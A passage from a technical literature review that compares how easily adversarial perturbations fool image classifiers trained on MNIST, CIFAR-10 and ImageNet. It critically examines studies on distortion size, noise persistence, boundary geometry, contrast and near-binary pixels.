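Most of these studies used one or two ImageNet networks, so their results depend partly on the choice of network. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, measured how much this choice matters by attacking 18 ImageNet networks from seven architecture families. They tested each network on the same 1,000 photographs, except those it already mislabelled. They repeated the experiment with only the 327 photographs that all 18 networks labelled correctly, and the results were consistent.

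The more accurate networks were generally easier to fool. For six networks with the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, Su and colleagues fitted the relation

distortion = a + b · log(classification error),

in which b is positive. According to their fit, halving the error goes with a fall of about 0.02 in L-infinity distortion, or roughly 60% of AlexNet's. This puts AlexNet at about 0.033, several times the figures for Inception v3 in the table. Networks from the same family had similar robustness, and architecture mattered more than the number of parameters. AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, was the most robust. A MobileNet with 1.5 million was among the most vulnerable, although its accuracy was only slightly higher than AlexNet's (59.1% against 56.9%).

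Su and colleagues' L2 results need more caution. To allow for different input sizes, they divided the L2 distortion by the number of pixels, whereas the usual correction divides by the square root of the number of pixel values. If they did exactly what they describe, a network with larger inputs gets a lower score even when it withstands the same change per pixel value. Inception v3 takes 299 by 299 pixels while many others take 224 by 224, so part of the L2 trend, but not the L-infinity trend, may come from the correction.

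The choice of ImageNet network can therefore change the size of the gap severalfold, but doesn't remove it. Iterative FGSM needed distortions of 0.17 to 0.26 to fool Weng and colleagues' MNIST networks, still five to eight times the approximate figure for AlexNet.

A trade-off between accuracy and robustness can't explain the gap either, because the MNIST networks are far more accurate than the ImageNet networks and also withstand more distortion. Some results within MNIST do resemble the ImageNet trend. When Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear classifiers with increasingly strong penalties on large weights, the test error rose from 7.4% to 20% and the minimum distortion rose from 0.062 to 0.14. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' more accurate MNIST network was also the more robust one. The relation between accuracy and robustness evidently depends on which networks are compared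 and how they were trained.

### The same growth law on all three data sets

Another group found a similarity between the data sets. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured "adversarial error", the accuracy that a network loses when an attacker uses a budget ε. For small budgets it followed a power law,

adversarial error ≈ A · ε^B,

with B between 0.9 and 1.3 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In other words, doubling a small budget roughly doubles the loss of accuracy. The law held for linear classifiers, deep networks and even a network that had memorised random labels for MNIST digits. It also held for FGSM, its L2 version and PGD. It did depend on the attack to some extent, since a one-step attack aimed at the least likely label gave exponents of 1.8 to 2.5.

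Their explanation starts from the margin, meaning the difference between a network's highest raw score and the second highest:

1. For a small distortion, each score changes almost in proportion to ε. The attack closes the margin at a rate k, which depends on the network and which Cubuk and colleagues average over the images.
2. An image with margin m therefore changes label at a budget of about m/k.
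3. The share of images that change label at budget ε is the share with a margin below kε.
4. Near zero, margins are spread roughly evenly, with some density C. The share below kε is then about C · k · ε.

The last step gives an exponent of 1 for every network, and the constant A is C · k. Both C and k can differ between MNIST and ImageNet. Suppose A is 30 times larger for an ImageNet network than for an MNIST network. If the ImageNet network loses 10% of its accuracy at a budget of 0.001, the MNIST network loses 10% at 0.03. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two results are parallel lines. Their slope describes how errors accumulate, and the distance between them is the gap in robustness.

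The power law also describes only small budgets. On ImageNet, Cubuk and colleagues fitted it to budgets below 0.2 on the 0–255 scale, or about 0.0008 on the 0-to-1 scale. At that limit, the networks had lost 10% to 25% of their accuracy, even though the change is a fifth of a step in an 8-bit image. At large budgets the error levels off, so the law doesn't describe the images that are hardest to fool, but an average minimum distortion includes them.

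Cubuk and colleagues concluded that high-dimensional data are not the reason adversarial examples are so common. The shared exponent is evidence that small margins occur everywhere. It's weaker evidence about the gap between data sets, because the number of pixel values could still affect k.

### Could better attacks close the gap?

All the figures in the main table are upper bounds on the smallest distortion that fools each network. A better attack might reduce the MNIST figures more than the ImageNet ones and so narrow the gap. Ruling this out requires a lower bound, a distance within which no distortion can change the network's label.

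Weng and colleagues estimated one with a score they call CLEVER. Take the difference between the network's score for its current label and its score for the target label. If this difference is 10 and can fall by at most 5 per unit of distance, no distortion shorter than 2 can reach the target. In general,

lower bound = (score of current label − score of target label) / L,

where L is the steepest rate at which the difference can change near the image. Nobody can check every nearby point, so Weng and colleagues estimated L from samples. They drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points around each image and recorded the steepest rate in each batch. They then fitted a distribution with a finite upper end to these 500 values and used that end as their estimate of L.

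With random targets, the estimated lower bound on the L2 distortion needed to fool the convolutional MNIST network averaged 1.23, while attacks on the three ImageNet networks succeeded with average distortions of 0.60 to 0.65. In L-infinity, the MNIST lower bound averaged 0.088, and the ImageNet attacks succeeded at 0.010 to 0.012. If the estimates are right, no attack could fool this MNIST network with an average distortion as small as those that fooled the ImageNet networks, by either measure.

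The estimates are not guaranteed lower bounds, because sampling can miss the steepest point, which makes L too small and the bound too high. A true lower bound never exceeds the distortion of a successful attack, but the L2 score for Inception v3 did on 23% of the photographs with random targets. The average score for the simpler MNIST network also exceeded the average attack distortion when the target was the runner-up label (1.38 against 1.13). Still, the convolutional network's estimate would have to be almost twice the true minimum for this error to account for its whole L2 gap.

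Even exact minimum distances wouldn't explain the gap, because the MNIST and ImageNet networks differ in several ways at once, as in the 2015 experiment. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks are more alike. Both have ten classes and the same sequence of layers, although most layers have more units in the CIFAR-10 network. With random targets, fooling the MNIST network still took about five times as much L2 distortion, so MNIST's greater robustness doesn't depend on a comparison with a thousand classes or very large images.

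CIFAR-10 is an imperfect substitute for ImageNet in these measurements. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network needed the smallest L2 distortion of the three, averaging 0.33 for random targets, compared with 0.96 for Inception v3. It had also overfitted, with 98% accuracy on its training images and 80% on new ones, while the MNIST network reached 99.5% on new ones. The MNIST network may therefore be harder to fool than the CIFAR-10 network partly because it generalises better and partly because its images lack the colours, backgrounds and varied objects of CIFAR-10's photographs. Attacks on the finished networks can't determine how much each factor contributes.

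## Random noise and boundary geometry around digits and photographs

A minimum distortion locates a single point on the decision boundary. It doesn't measure how close the boundary is in other directions, or how far the wrong label extends beyond it. Researchers have studied both by adding random noise to images and by searching for the boundary in many directions. Most of this work uses MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only some includes ImageNet.

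### Noise and blur on attacked digits

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried to restore the correct labels of attacked MNIST digits by perturbing them further. They expected the regions of mislabelled images, which they called "blind-spots", to be small enough for a random perturbation to move most digits out. Their attacks made four networks misclassify at least 99.6% of the digits, with an average RMS distortion between 0.084 and 0.098.

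Blurring the digits with an 11-pixel kernel cut the convolutional network's error on adversarial digits from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on unaltered digits from 0.9% to 4.0%. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input and all the hidden layers let the network classify just over 35% of the adversarial digits correctly, with a similar rise in error on unaltered digits. That noise was about as large per pixel as the adversarial distortions. Neither method brought the error close to its level on unaltered digits, and Gu and Rigazio concluded that the blind spots are relatively large.

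The noise result is better evidence for this than the blur result. Blurring removes fine detail by averaging neighbouring pixels, so its partial success suggests that much of the distortion is fine detail. But the noise test doesn't measure only the region around an image, because some of the noise was added to the hidden layers.

Gu and Rigazio also trained a second network to turn adversarial digits back into the originals, and it restored more than 90% of the labels. But when they attacked the two networks together, the average distortion fell to between 0.038 and 0.051, roughly half of that needed to fool the original classifiers. The digits were the same, so the large distortions on MNIST can't be due to the images alone.

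### How much noise a label withstands

Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, measured each image's stability under random noise with a single number called persistence. An image is stable at noise level σ if at least 70% of its noisy copies keep its label, where each copy has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The image's persistence is the largest σ for which it is stable at every lower noise level, which Bell estimated by bisection.

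The 70% threshold is arbitrary. *Persistent Classification* (2024), the paper version of Bell's chapter, explains that thresholds close to 100% need far more samples because label changes become rare.

Persistence is easy to calculate for a single flat boundary at L2 distance D. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is σ. The label therefore survives with probability Φ(D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This equals 0.7 when D/σ is about 0.52, so

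persistence ≈ 1.9 × D.

An image exactly on the boundary has a persistence of zero, because half of the noise pushes it across. The persistence of an adversarial image therefore depends heavily on how far past the boundary the attack moved it.

For MNIST, Bell trained networks of increasing complexity and attacked them with L-BFGS, using 300 original and 300 adversarial digits for each. The ImageNet figures cover two pretrained networks, several attacks, and photographs of goldfinches only. A selection follows:

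| Network | RMS distortion | Persistence, originals | Persistence, adversarial images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, single layer, weak penalty on weights | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| MNIST, single layer, strong penalty on weights | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.086 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 channels | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 16 channels | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.099 |
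| MNIST, convolutional, 512 channels | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.093 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0194 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0154 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

On the convolutional MNIST networks with at least four channels, the original digits withstood 5 to 13 times as much noise as the adversarial ones. On ImageNet, the original photographs withstood about 3 times as much noise as the adversarial ones with AlexNet and about 13 times as much with VGG16. These ranges overlap, so this measure shows no clear difference between the data sets.

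In the single-layer networks, by contrast, the adversarial digits are more stable than the originals. Bell attributes this to the size of the distortions, which must be very large to fool such simple classifiers and so carry the digit deep into the wrong region. But much of the distortion appears to have been unnecessary. If the strongly penalised classifier is linear, an average persistence of 12.22 means that the adversarial digits lay an average L2 distance of at least 6.4 past the boundary. The distortions averaged 7.8 in L2 length, so on average the attack must have reached the wrong label within the first 1.4. Szegedy and colleagues' distortions for a similar classifier were also only half as large.

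The absolute noise levels are harder to interpret. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 pushes many pixel values below black or above white. Bell's published algorithm doesn't clip them, so the classifier is labelling arrays of numbers that could never occur as images.

The ImageNet persistence values are also doubtful because they may be on a different scale from the distortions. If the scale were the same, random noise slightly smaller than an adversarial distortion would change the label of an original photograph in 30% of cases. But Tabacof and Valle found that random noise as large as their distortions, which were smaller than Bell's, seldom changed the labels of original photographs. Bell's plots for individual photographs also use noise levels up to 2, more than 100 times the average persistence in the table. The table's values therefore don't establish that digits withstand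 50 times as much random noise as photographs. The ratios between original and adversarial photographs are still usable if both have the same scale.

### Successive directions to the boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, used a systematic search in place of random noise. Their method maps the directions in which the boundary is closest to an image:

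1. Find the shortest distortion that changes the label to any wrong one while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.
2. Search again for the shortest such distortion, but require it to be orthogonal to the first. Two distortions are orthogonal if multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero.
3. Continue in this way, making each new distortion orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

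The distortions found this way span a subspace around the image. Paiton and colleagues then drew 100 random directions within it and used bisection to find the boundary along each. The search is greedy and the optimiser is imperfect, so the distances are upper bounds, as in other attacks.

They applied the method to 100 CIFAR-10 photographs and 500 MNIST digits, all of which the networks labelled correctly. The main CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional design. One version had ordinary training and another had adversarial training. The study has no ImageNet results.

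The table gives the accuracy of the normally trained networks when each image moves a fixed L2 length along its first, second, third, fifth or tenth direction:

| Data set and L2 length | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 51.43% | 62.86% | 70.48% | 79.06% | 83.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 1.91% | 4.76% | 5.72% | 7.62% | 10.48% |
| MNIST, 2 | 1.77% | 18.34% | 47.91% | 83.54% | 93.55% |
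| MNIST, 4 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 15.05% | 32.74% |
| MNIST, 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.98% | 16.55% |

Along the closest direction, accuracy falls to about 2% at a length of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and at a length of 2 on MNIST. The MNIST length is eight times as large. Converting both to RMS distortion is simple arithmetic, though Paiton and colleagues don't do it:

- CIFAR-10: 0.25 / √3,072 = 0.0045
- MNIST: 2 / √784 = 0.071

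The change per pixel value is therefore about 16 times as large on MNIST. This ratio is rough because Paiton and colleagues tested only a few widely spaced lengths. The percentages also seem to be the share of images that kept their label multiplied by the network's test accuracy. If so, 1.91% represents two photographs and 1.77% represents nine digits. But the eightfold L2 gap agrees with Carlini and Wagner's averages for the easiest target.

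The two datasets also differ in the later directions. On CIFAR-10, moving a photograph 0.25 along its tenth direction still fools the network almost 90% of the time. On MNIST, moving a digit 2 along its first direction is enough to fool the network, but moving it that far along its fifth seldom is. At a length of 6 along the tenth direction, 24 times the CIFAR-10 length, the network is still 16.55% accurate. An attacker therefore has many almost equally effective ways to alter a small photograph, but only a few ways to fool the network with a short change to a digit.

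The tenth-direction figures for MNIST need some caution. Later directions should be no closer to the boundary than earlier ones, so accuracy at a fixed length shouldn't fall from one direction to the next. But at a length of 4, it falls from 37.46% along the ninth direction to 32.74% along the tenth. One possible reason is that digits drop out of the average when the search finds no further direction for them, leaving those that are easier to fool.

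Adversarial training narrows the gap between the data sets. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has 2.72% accuracy at a perturbation length of 2 along the closest direction, while the MNIST network has 68.99% at that length and 0.59% at 4. The L2 gap is thus roughly twofold for these networks, compared with eightfold for the normally trained ones. The two training procedures may not have been equally strong, so the exact reduction is not very informative, but the distance to the boundary clearly depends on training as well as on the images. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected this distance much more than the choice between ResNet-50 and a larger network did.

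The boundary curved more sharply overall on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but this may be due to the difference in distance. Curvature is the inverse of a radius, so enlarging a boundary eightfold without changing its shape would divide its curvature by eight. The lower curvature on MNIST therefore doesn't show that its boundaries have a simpler shape.

### How pixel limits restrict attacks on digits

Paiton and colleagues had more trouble finding adversarial directions for MNIST digits than for CIFAR-10 photographs. They found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits, but at least 50 for every photograph, and they stopped searching at 50. They attributed this difference to the digits' pixel values, which lie very close to the limits of the valid range.

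In a purely black-and-white digit, an attacker can only brighten black pixels and darken white ones. Two valid distortions that change the same pixel must therefore change it in the same direction, so the product of the two changes is positive. Distortions are orthogonal only if these products sum to zero, which here requires that they have no changed pixels in common. Each new orthogonal distortion must use pixels that no earlier one changed, and the attacker soon runs out of useful pixels. Real digits have some grey pixels at the edges of strokes, which loosens this restriction. In a photograph, most pixels can become either brighter or darker, so two distortions can change the same pixels and still be orthogonal.

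The same limits affect the random directions within the subspace. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the normally trained MNIST network, the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range 90% of the time. A high figure is expected because a random direction combines the six distortions with positive or negative weights, and a negative weight would make black pixels darker than black. On a purely black-and-white digit, the direction is valid only if all six weights are positive, which has a 1 in 64 chance. On CIFAR-10, at least 40% of the sampled directions reached the boundary within the valid range, even in larger subspaces.

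The small number of directions on MNIST is therefore partly due to how the images use the pixel scale. The boundary may continue close to the digit in many more directions, but only for inputs that aren't valid images. Paiton and colleagues observed that most of their adversarial MNIST digits lie in a thin region between the decision boundary and the pixel limits. This qualifies Gu and Rigazio's conclusion about large blind spots, because a mislabelled region can be large in the space of all numerical inputs while only a thin part of it contains valid images.

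Pixel limits can also lengthen the shortest distortion, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. For a linear classifier, the shortest distortion without limits changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. On a purely black-and-white digit, the attacker can use only the pixels that are free to move in the helpful direction. If these account for half of the sum of the squared weights, the shortest valid distortion is √2, or about 1.4, times as long as it would be without limits. An eightfold increase would require the limits to block more than 98% of that sum. A deep network could behave differently, and the calculation covers only the attack, not whether training on nearly black-and-white images makes a network more robust.

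Pixel limits have also skewed earlier measurements. Some researchers built sets of orthogonal distortions and then clipped pixel values to the valid range. Clipping changes a distortion's direction, so the set may no longer be orthogonal. Paiton and colleagues tested two such methods, by Florian Tramèr and colleagues and by Warren He and colleagues, on 100 MNIST digits and found that no pair of distortions was orthogonal after clipping. Estimates of the number of adversarial directions around a digit are therefore unreliable if they depend on clipping.

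### Which of the 2015 contrasts hold up

Bell's measurements show the same main contrast as Tabacof and Valle's, with larger distortions per pixel value on MNIST than on ImageNet. With L-BFGS, the average distortion was 0.089 for an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 0.0107 for VGG16 on ImageNet, a ratio of about eight. The corresponding L2 lengths are 2.5 and roughly 4.2, so the total distortion was again larger on ImageNet. Paiton and colleagues also found larger distortions per pixel value on MNIST, but they compared it only with small photographs. In that comparison, the L2 distortions were also clearly larger on MNIST, which neither Bell nor Tabacof and Valle found against ImageNet.

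Tabacof and Valle also found that original images are more stable under noise than adversarial ones. Bell's results show the same pattern for the ImageNet networks and all the convolutional MNIST networks.

There is less support for their finding that OverFeat's adversarial photographs needed the strongest noise, relative to their distortions, before they lost the wrong label. In Bell's results, the ratio of adversarial persistence to distortion is 0.07 to 0.25 on ImageNet and 0.2 to 0.9 on the convolutional MNIST networks, which is the opposite order. This contradiction is tentative because the scale of the ImageNet persistence values is uncertain and Bell's attacks, which differed between the two data sets, may have stopped at different distances past the boundary.

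None of these researchers tested whether labels change more abruptly on ImageNet than on MNIST as the noise grows. Persistence records only the noise level at which the share of noisy copies that keep the label drops to 70%. Measuring abruptness would require a second level, such as the one for 30%, and a comparison of the two levels on both data sets. The researchers also didn't compare normal with heavy-tailed noise. Gu and Rigazio used only normal noise, as did Bell, and Paiton and colleagues searched along fixed directions.

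## Controlled experiments that change the images or the task

Several groups have tested which differences between digits and photographs matter for robustness by changing the data and retraining the network with the same architecture and training procedure. Most used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only a few changed ImageNet photographs.

### Digits and photographs in the same picture

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether MNIST networks are robust because of the images or because of the task of reading digits. To match the format of CIFAR-10, they enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels. They trained three kinds of network on each data set: LeNet (a small convolutional network), ResNet50, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 7,500 units. For each kind, they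 used the same 20 sets of random starting weights on both data sets, so that chance differences in those weights couldn't favour either one.

They attacked the networks with FGSM at nine budgets from 0 to 0.3 and condensed the results into one score. If f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε, the score is

R = [1 / (f(ε₀) · (ε₁ − ε₀))] · ∫ f(ε) dε, integrated from ε₀ to ε₁,

with ε₀ = 0 and ε₁ = 0.3. This is the area under the accuracy curve, divided by the area there would be if the attack had no effect. A network whose accuracy never drops scores 1, and one whose accuracy falls in a straight line to zero at 0.3 scores 0.5. Dividing by f(ε₀), the accuracy on unaltered images, keeps a network from scoring higher merely because it started with fewer mistakes. Multiplying R by 0.3 gives roughly the average budget that a correctly labelled image withstood, with anything above 0.3 counted as 0.3.

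To separate the images from the task, Kunhardt and colleagues also made blends, each the average of one digit and one photograph:

blend = 0.5 × digit + 0.5 × photograph.

They trained some networks to name the digit in the blend and others to name the object. Both tasks used the same kind of image and had ten classes. The pairing of digits with photographs changed throughout training, so a network couldn't learn to associate particular digits with particular objects.

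The table gives the average scores of the fully trained networks:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Blends, naming the digit | Blends, naming the object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 | 0.255 | 0.087 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 0.296 | 0.084 |
| Fully connected | 0.313 | 0.034 | 0.150 | 0.023 |

The MNIST networks scored 4 to 9 times as high as the CIFAR-10 networks, although the inputs had the same number of values. On the blends, the digit networks still scored about 3 to 7 times as high as the object networks. Overall pixel statistics can't explain that difference, because they were the same for both groups, and neither can the input size, the architecture or the number of classes.

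Changing the task in these blends also changes the visual evidence the network has to use, though. A digit network has to use the MNIST part of the blend, which consists of bright strokes on a black background, while an object network has to use a photograph with much subtler differences in brightness. The blends therefore don't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the visual evidence. They do show that a network can be hard or easy to fool on the same pictures, depending on which part of them determines the label.

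Some of the object networks' low scores also overstate their robustness, so the true gap is probably wider. Kunhardt and colleagues estimated the area by drawing straight lines between the nine budgets, and the smallest nonzero budget was 0.0125. A network that had lost all its accuracy by that budget would still score 0.021, so the fully connected object network's 0.023 is almost the lowest score this method normally produces. At large budgets, some of the CIFAR-10 networks also recovered towards 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, which raised their scores.

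The use of FGSM is another weakness. Kunhardt and colleagues chose it to save computing time. They acknowledged that it isn't a strong attack and wondered whether a stronger one would enlarge the differences. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' results suggest that it might, since the gap they measured between MNIST and ImageNet was several times as wide under DeepFool as under FGSM. But a single FGSM step can also fail on a network that a more careful attack would fool easily. Repeating the experiment with PGD would give better evidence of the size of the task effect.

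Kunhardt and colleagues found that pretraining a network on one data set made little difference to its robustness after further training on the other. LeNet scored 0.503 on MNIST after pretraining on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.521 without it. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.109 after pretraining on MNIST, compared with 0.097 without it. The other architectures' scores also changed little with pretraining. Digit networks therefore gain their robustness from training on digits and lose most of it when they are trained further on photographs.

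### Contrast

Kunhardt and colleagues also found that blends were generally less robust than the original images, which they attributed to the added complexity of a conflicting picture. A simpler possible explanation, which they didn't test, is reduced contrast. Blending halves the contrast of the digit, so a stroke that was 1 unit brighter than its background is now only 0.5 brighter, while the attacker's budget stays the same. Even if a network ignored the photograph completely, a distortion half as large would fool it, so its score should fall to about half.

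The digit scores did fall to about half their MNIST values, to 49% for LeNet, 52% for ResNet50 and 48% for the fully connected network. This is an inference from the published scores, and it doesn't prove that the photograph has no effect of its own. Training networks on half-contrast digits against plain grey would show whether it does. The object scores fell less, to between 61% and 90% of the CIFAR-10 scores, but they are too close to the minimum score and to guessing for these ratios to mean much.

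Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the effect of contrast by training separate networks on images with half, normal and double contrast. They did this for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They attacked the networks with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and an iterative version of FGSM, at L-infinity budgets of 2/255 to 16/255.

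On MNIST, contrast hardly affected accuracy on unaltered digits, with 97.97% at half contrast, 98.34% at normal contrast and 98.44% at double. Under attack, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others at 2/255, and 33 points less accurate under FGSM at 16/255. Doubling the contrast gave a smaller gain of 2 to 4 points. The CIFAR networks were also mostly more robust at higher contrast, although double contrast sometimes did worse than normal contrast at 16/255.

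Halving the contrast at a fixed budget is much like doubling the budget, so the direction of the effect is expected. Its size is less trustworthy, because a deficit of 7 points at two steps out of 255 is surprisingly large. Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 33 steps to fool their undefended MNIST network, even with the easiest target. Pan and Zufelt trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images, and a mirrored digit is often not a proper digit, so their networks may have been unusually fragile.

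Overall contrast also can't explain much of the gap that Tabacof and Valle reported. Pixel values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, reached when half are black and half are white. The preprocessing for OverFeat divided photographs by a standard deviation of 61.9 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.24 on the 0–1 scale. Digits can therefore have at most about twice the overall contrast of those photographs, while the distortions differed by a factor of ten to twelve per pixel value. The details that distinguish one class from another could differ in contrast by more than a factor of two, but none of these experiments measured that.

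### Pixels close to black or white

The pixel values of digits and photographs differ in more than overall contrast. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of near-binary pixels by altering both data sets to make them more alike while keeping the pictures recognisable.

One study smoothed the digits by setting each pixel to its original value or the average of its neighbourhood, whichever was brighter. This leaves the strokes white and surrounds them with grey. The study also included a binarised version, with every pixel rounded to black or white.

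They did the opposite to the CIFAR-10 photographs with an operation they call saturation:

new value = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2.

At p = 2 the image stays the same. Higher values of p push each pixel towards black or white. At p = 16, for example, two nearly identical greys of 0.45 and 0.55 become 0.13 and 0.87. An infinite p makes the image binary. Values below 2 pull pixels towards mid-grey.

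For each version, they trained one network normally and another adversarially with PGD. They attacked the adversarially trained networks with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A selection of their results follows, in which "clean" accuracy means accuracy on images that nobody has attacked:

| Version | Clean accuracy, normal training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
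| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
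| CIFAR-10, fully binary | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

The normally trained network's clean accuracy fell by about 2 points between the original photographs and p = 16, while its robust accuracy rose by 36. At p = 16 the attack changed only 1.6% of the network's predictions, so nearly all the remaining errors were ones it also made without the attack. On MNIST, the heaviest smoothing lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 12.

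A plausible mechanism, based on Goodfellow and colleagues' point about binary pixels, is that a network can undo a change of up to 0.3 by rounding. A network doesn't have to round its inputs, but adversarial training rewards it for learning something similar. In a photograph, a pixel at 0.5 could originally have had any nearby value, so rounding can't recover it.

When Ding and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a network one-sixteenth as wide, robust accuracy still rose with saturation, from 35.0% on the original photographs to 69.2% on the binary ones. On smoothed MNIST, widening the network beyond its standard size did not consistently improve robust accuracy.

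They also found that reducing Fashion-MNIST images to outlines with an edge detector made the clothes harder to classify and also much harder to attack, with the image size and the ten classes unchanged. On the full images, normal training gave 92.7% clean accuracy, but an adversarially trained network had only 65.3% robust accuracy. On the outlines, clean accuracy was 88.3% and robust accuracy was 86.6%. This is good evidence against the idea that digits are robust simply because they are easy to classify.

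### Why clean accuracy can stay the same while robustness changes

Ding and colleagues give a mathematical reason for expecting the two accuracies to come apart. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, h*, for a given distribution of images and labels. Suppose that someone transforms all the images with a function T that has an inverse. A classifier can then undo the transformation and apply h* to the result:

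h_new(x) = h*(T⁻¹(x)).

It makes the same mistakes that h* made on the original images, so the Bayes error doesn't change. The robust error can change, because T can move images closer to the decision boundary or further from it while the attacker's budget stays the same.

Their example uses images with d pixels whose values are uniformly random between 0 and 1. First, let the label depend on whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5. An attacker with an L-infinity budget ε can change the label only if that pixel is within ε of 0.5, so the robust error is 2ε. Now rearrange the images so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the pixels exceeds d/2. The best classifier still makes no mistakes on clean images, but its robust error is at least

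1 − 1/(4dε²).

With 784 pixels and a perturbation budget of 0.1, the robust error is 20% for the one-pixel rule and at least 96.8% for the sum rule. The sum rule does worse because the attacker can shift every pixel a little in the same direction, and together these shifts change the sum by far more than it usually varies.

This result applies to saturation at any finite p, which is invertible except for rounding to 256 levels. It doesn't strictly cover binarisation, which discards information, and that loss probably caused clean accuracy to fall to 80.3% on fully binary photographs. The theorem also concerns the best possible classifier, and a trained network may be far from it.

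A second, more pessimistic theoretical result applies to any perfectly accurate classifier. If images are spread uniformly over the cube of all possible pixel values and belong to ten equally common classes, an L2 perturbation of at most 0.5 can fool the classifier on at least 94% of them. If images are instead spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1 with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has values, 0.09 is enough for 97%. Ding and colleagues suggested that this might partly explain why CIFAR-10 classifiers are less robust, because they considered CIFAR-10 images closer to the ball than to the cube.

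The limit in the cube result clearly doesn't apply to real digits. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distortion of 1.36 for the easiest target on MNIST, almost three times the 0.5 in the theorem. Uniformly random images look like static, while actual digits occupy a tiny part of the space. Ding and colleagues acknowledged this and trained a network on binarised MNIST with a method that gives a mathematical guarantee of robustness. The network was 97.65% accurate on clean digits, and no attack within the budget could raise its error above 3.00%, a guarantee that doesn't depend on how good the available attacks are.

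On the original MNIST, the same method could only guarantee an error of at most 37.70%. The true error might be much lower, since such guarantees are often loose, and the adversarially trained network in the table had an error of only 4.9% under PGD. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much binarisation improves robustness, although robustness under PGD also improved.

### Two explanations that Ding and colleagues tested

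One possible explanation is the limits on pixel values, which left Paiton and colleagues with few separate directions in which to attack a digit. Ding and colleagues tested this on their own networks by letting PGD push pixel values beyond black and white. Robust accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.1% on binarised MNIST and from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully binary CIFAR-10, and it stayed at 95.1% on the original digits. The limits therefore contributed little to robustness here, but all of these networks were adversarially trained, and the limits might matter more for an undefended network.

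The other possible explanation was the distance between classes, which grows when pixels move towards black and white. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of the binarised and original digits until their classes were as close together, in L2 distance, as those of the smoothed digits. If only distance mattered, all three versions should have been equally robust, but in one such comparison robust accuracy was 98.6% for the binarised digits, 94.6% for the original and 91.3% for the smoothed.

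That comparison also supports the rounding explanation. Reducing the contrast of the binarised digits moved their two pixel values to about 0.09 and 0.91, away from 0 and 1. A perturbation of up to 0.3 can raise a dark pixel only to 0.39 and lower a bright one only to 0.61, so the two still don't overlap. The wide gap between the two pixel values seems to protect these digits, whether or not the values are pure black and white.

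These results still don't show that near-binary pixels account for the whole difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on even the most heavily smoothed digits was 83.1% at a budget of 0.3, almost ten times the budget at which robust accuracy on the original photographs was 43.2%. But smoothing is a mild change, because most of each image remains black. By Ding and colleagues' measure of how much room the pixel limits leave an attacker, digits smoothed over 5 pixels are only about 16% of the way from binary images to images with no pixel near a limit.

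The experiment also measures only how robust networks can become with adversarial training. Ding and colleagues don't report attacks on their normally trained networks, the kind that Tabacof and Valle compared. Normal training doesn't particularly reward a network for rounding its inputs, so near-binary pixels may help an undefended network less.

### Image size

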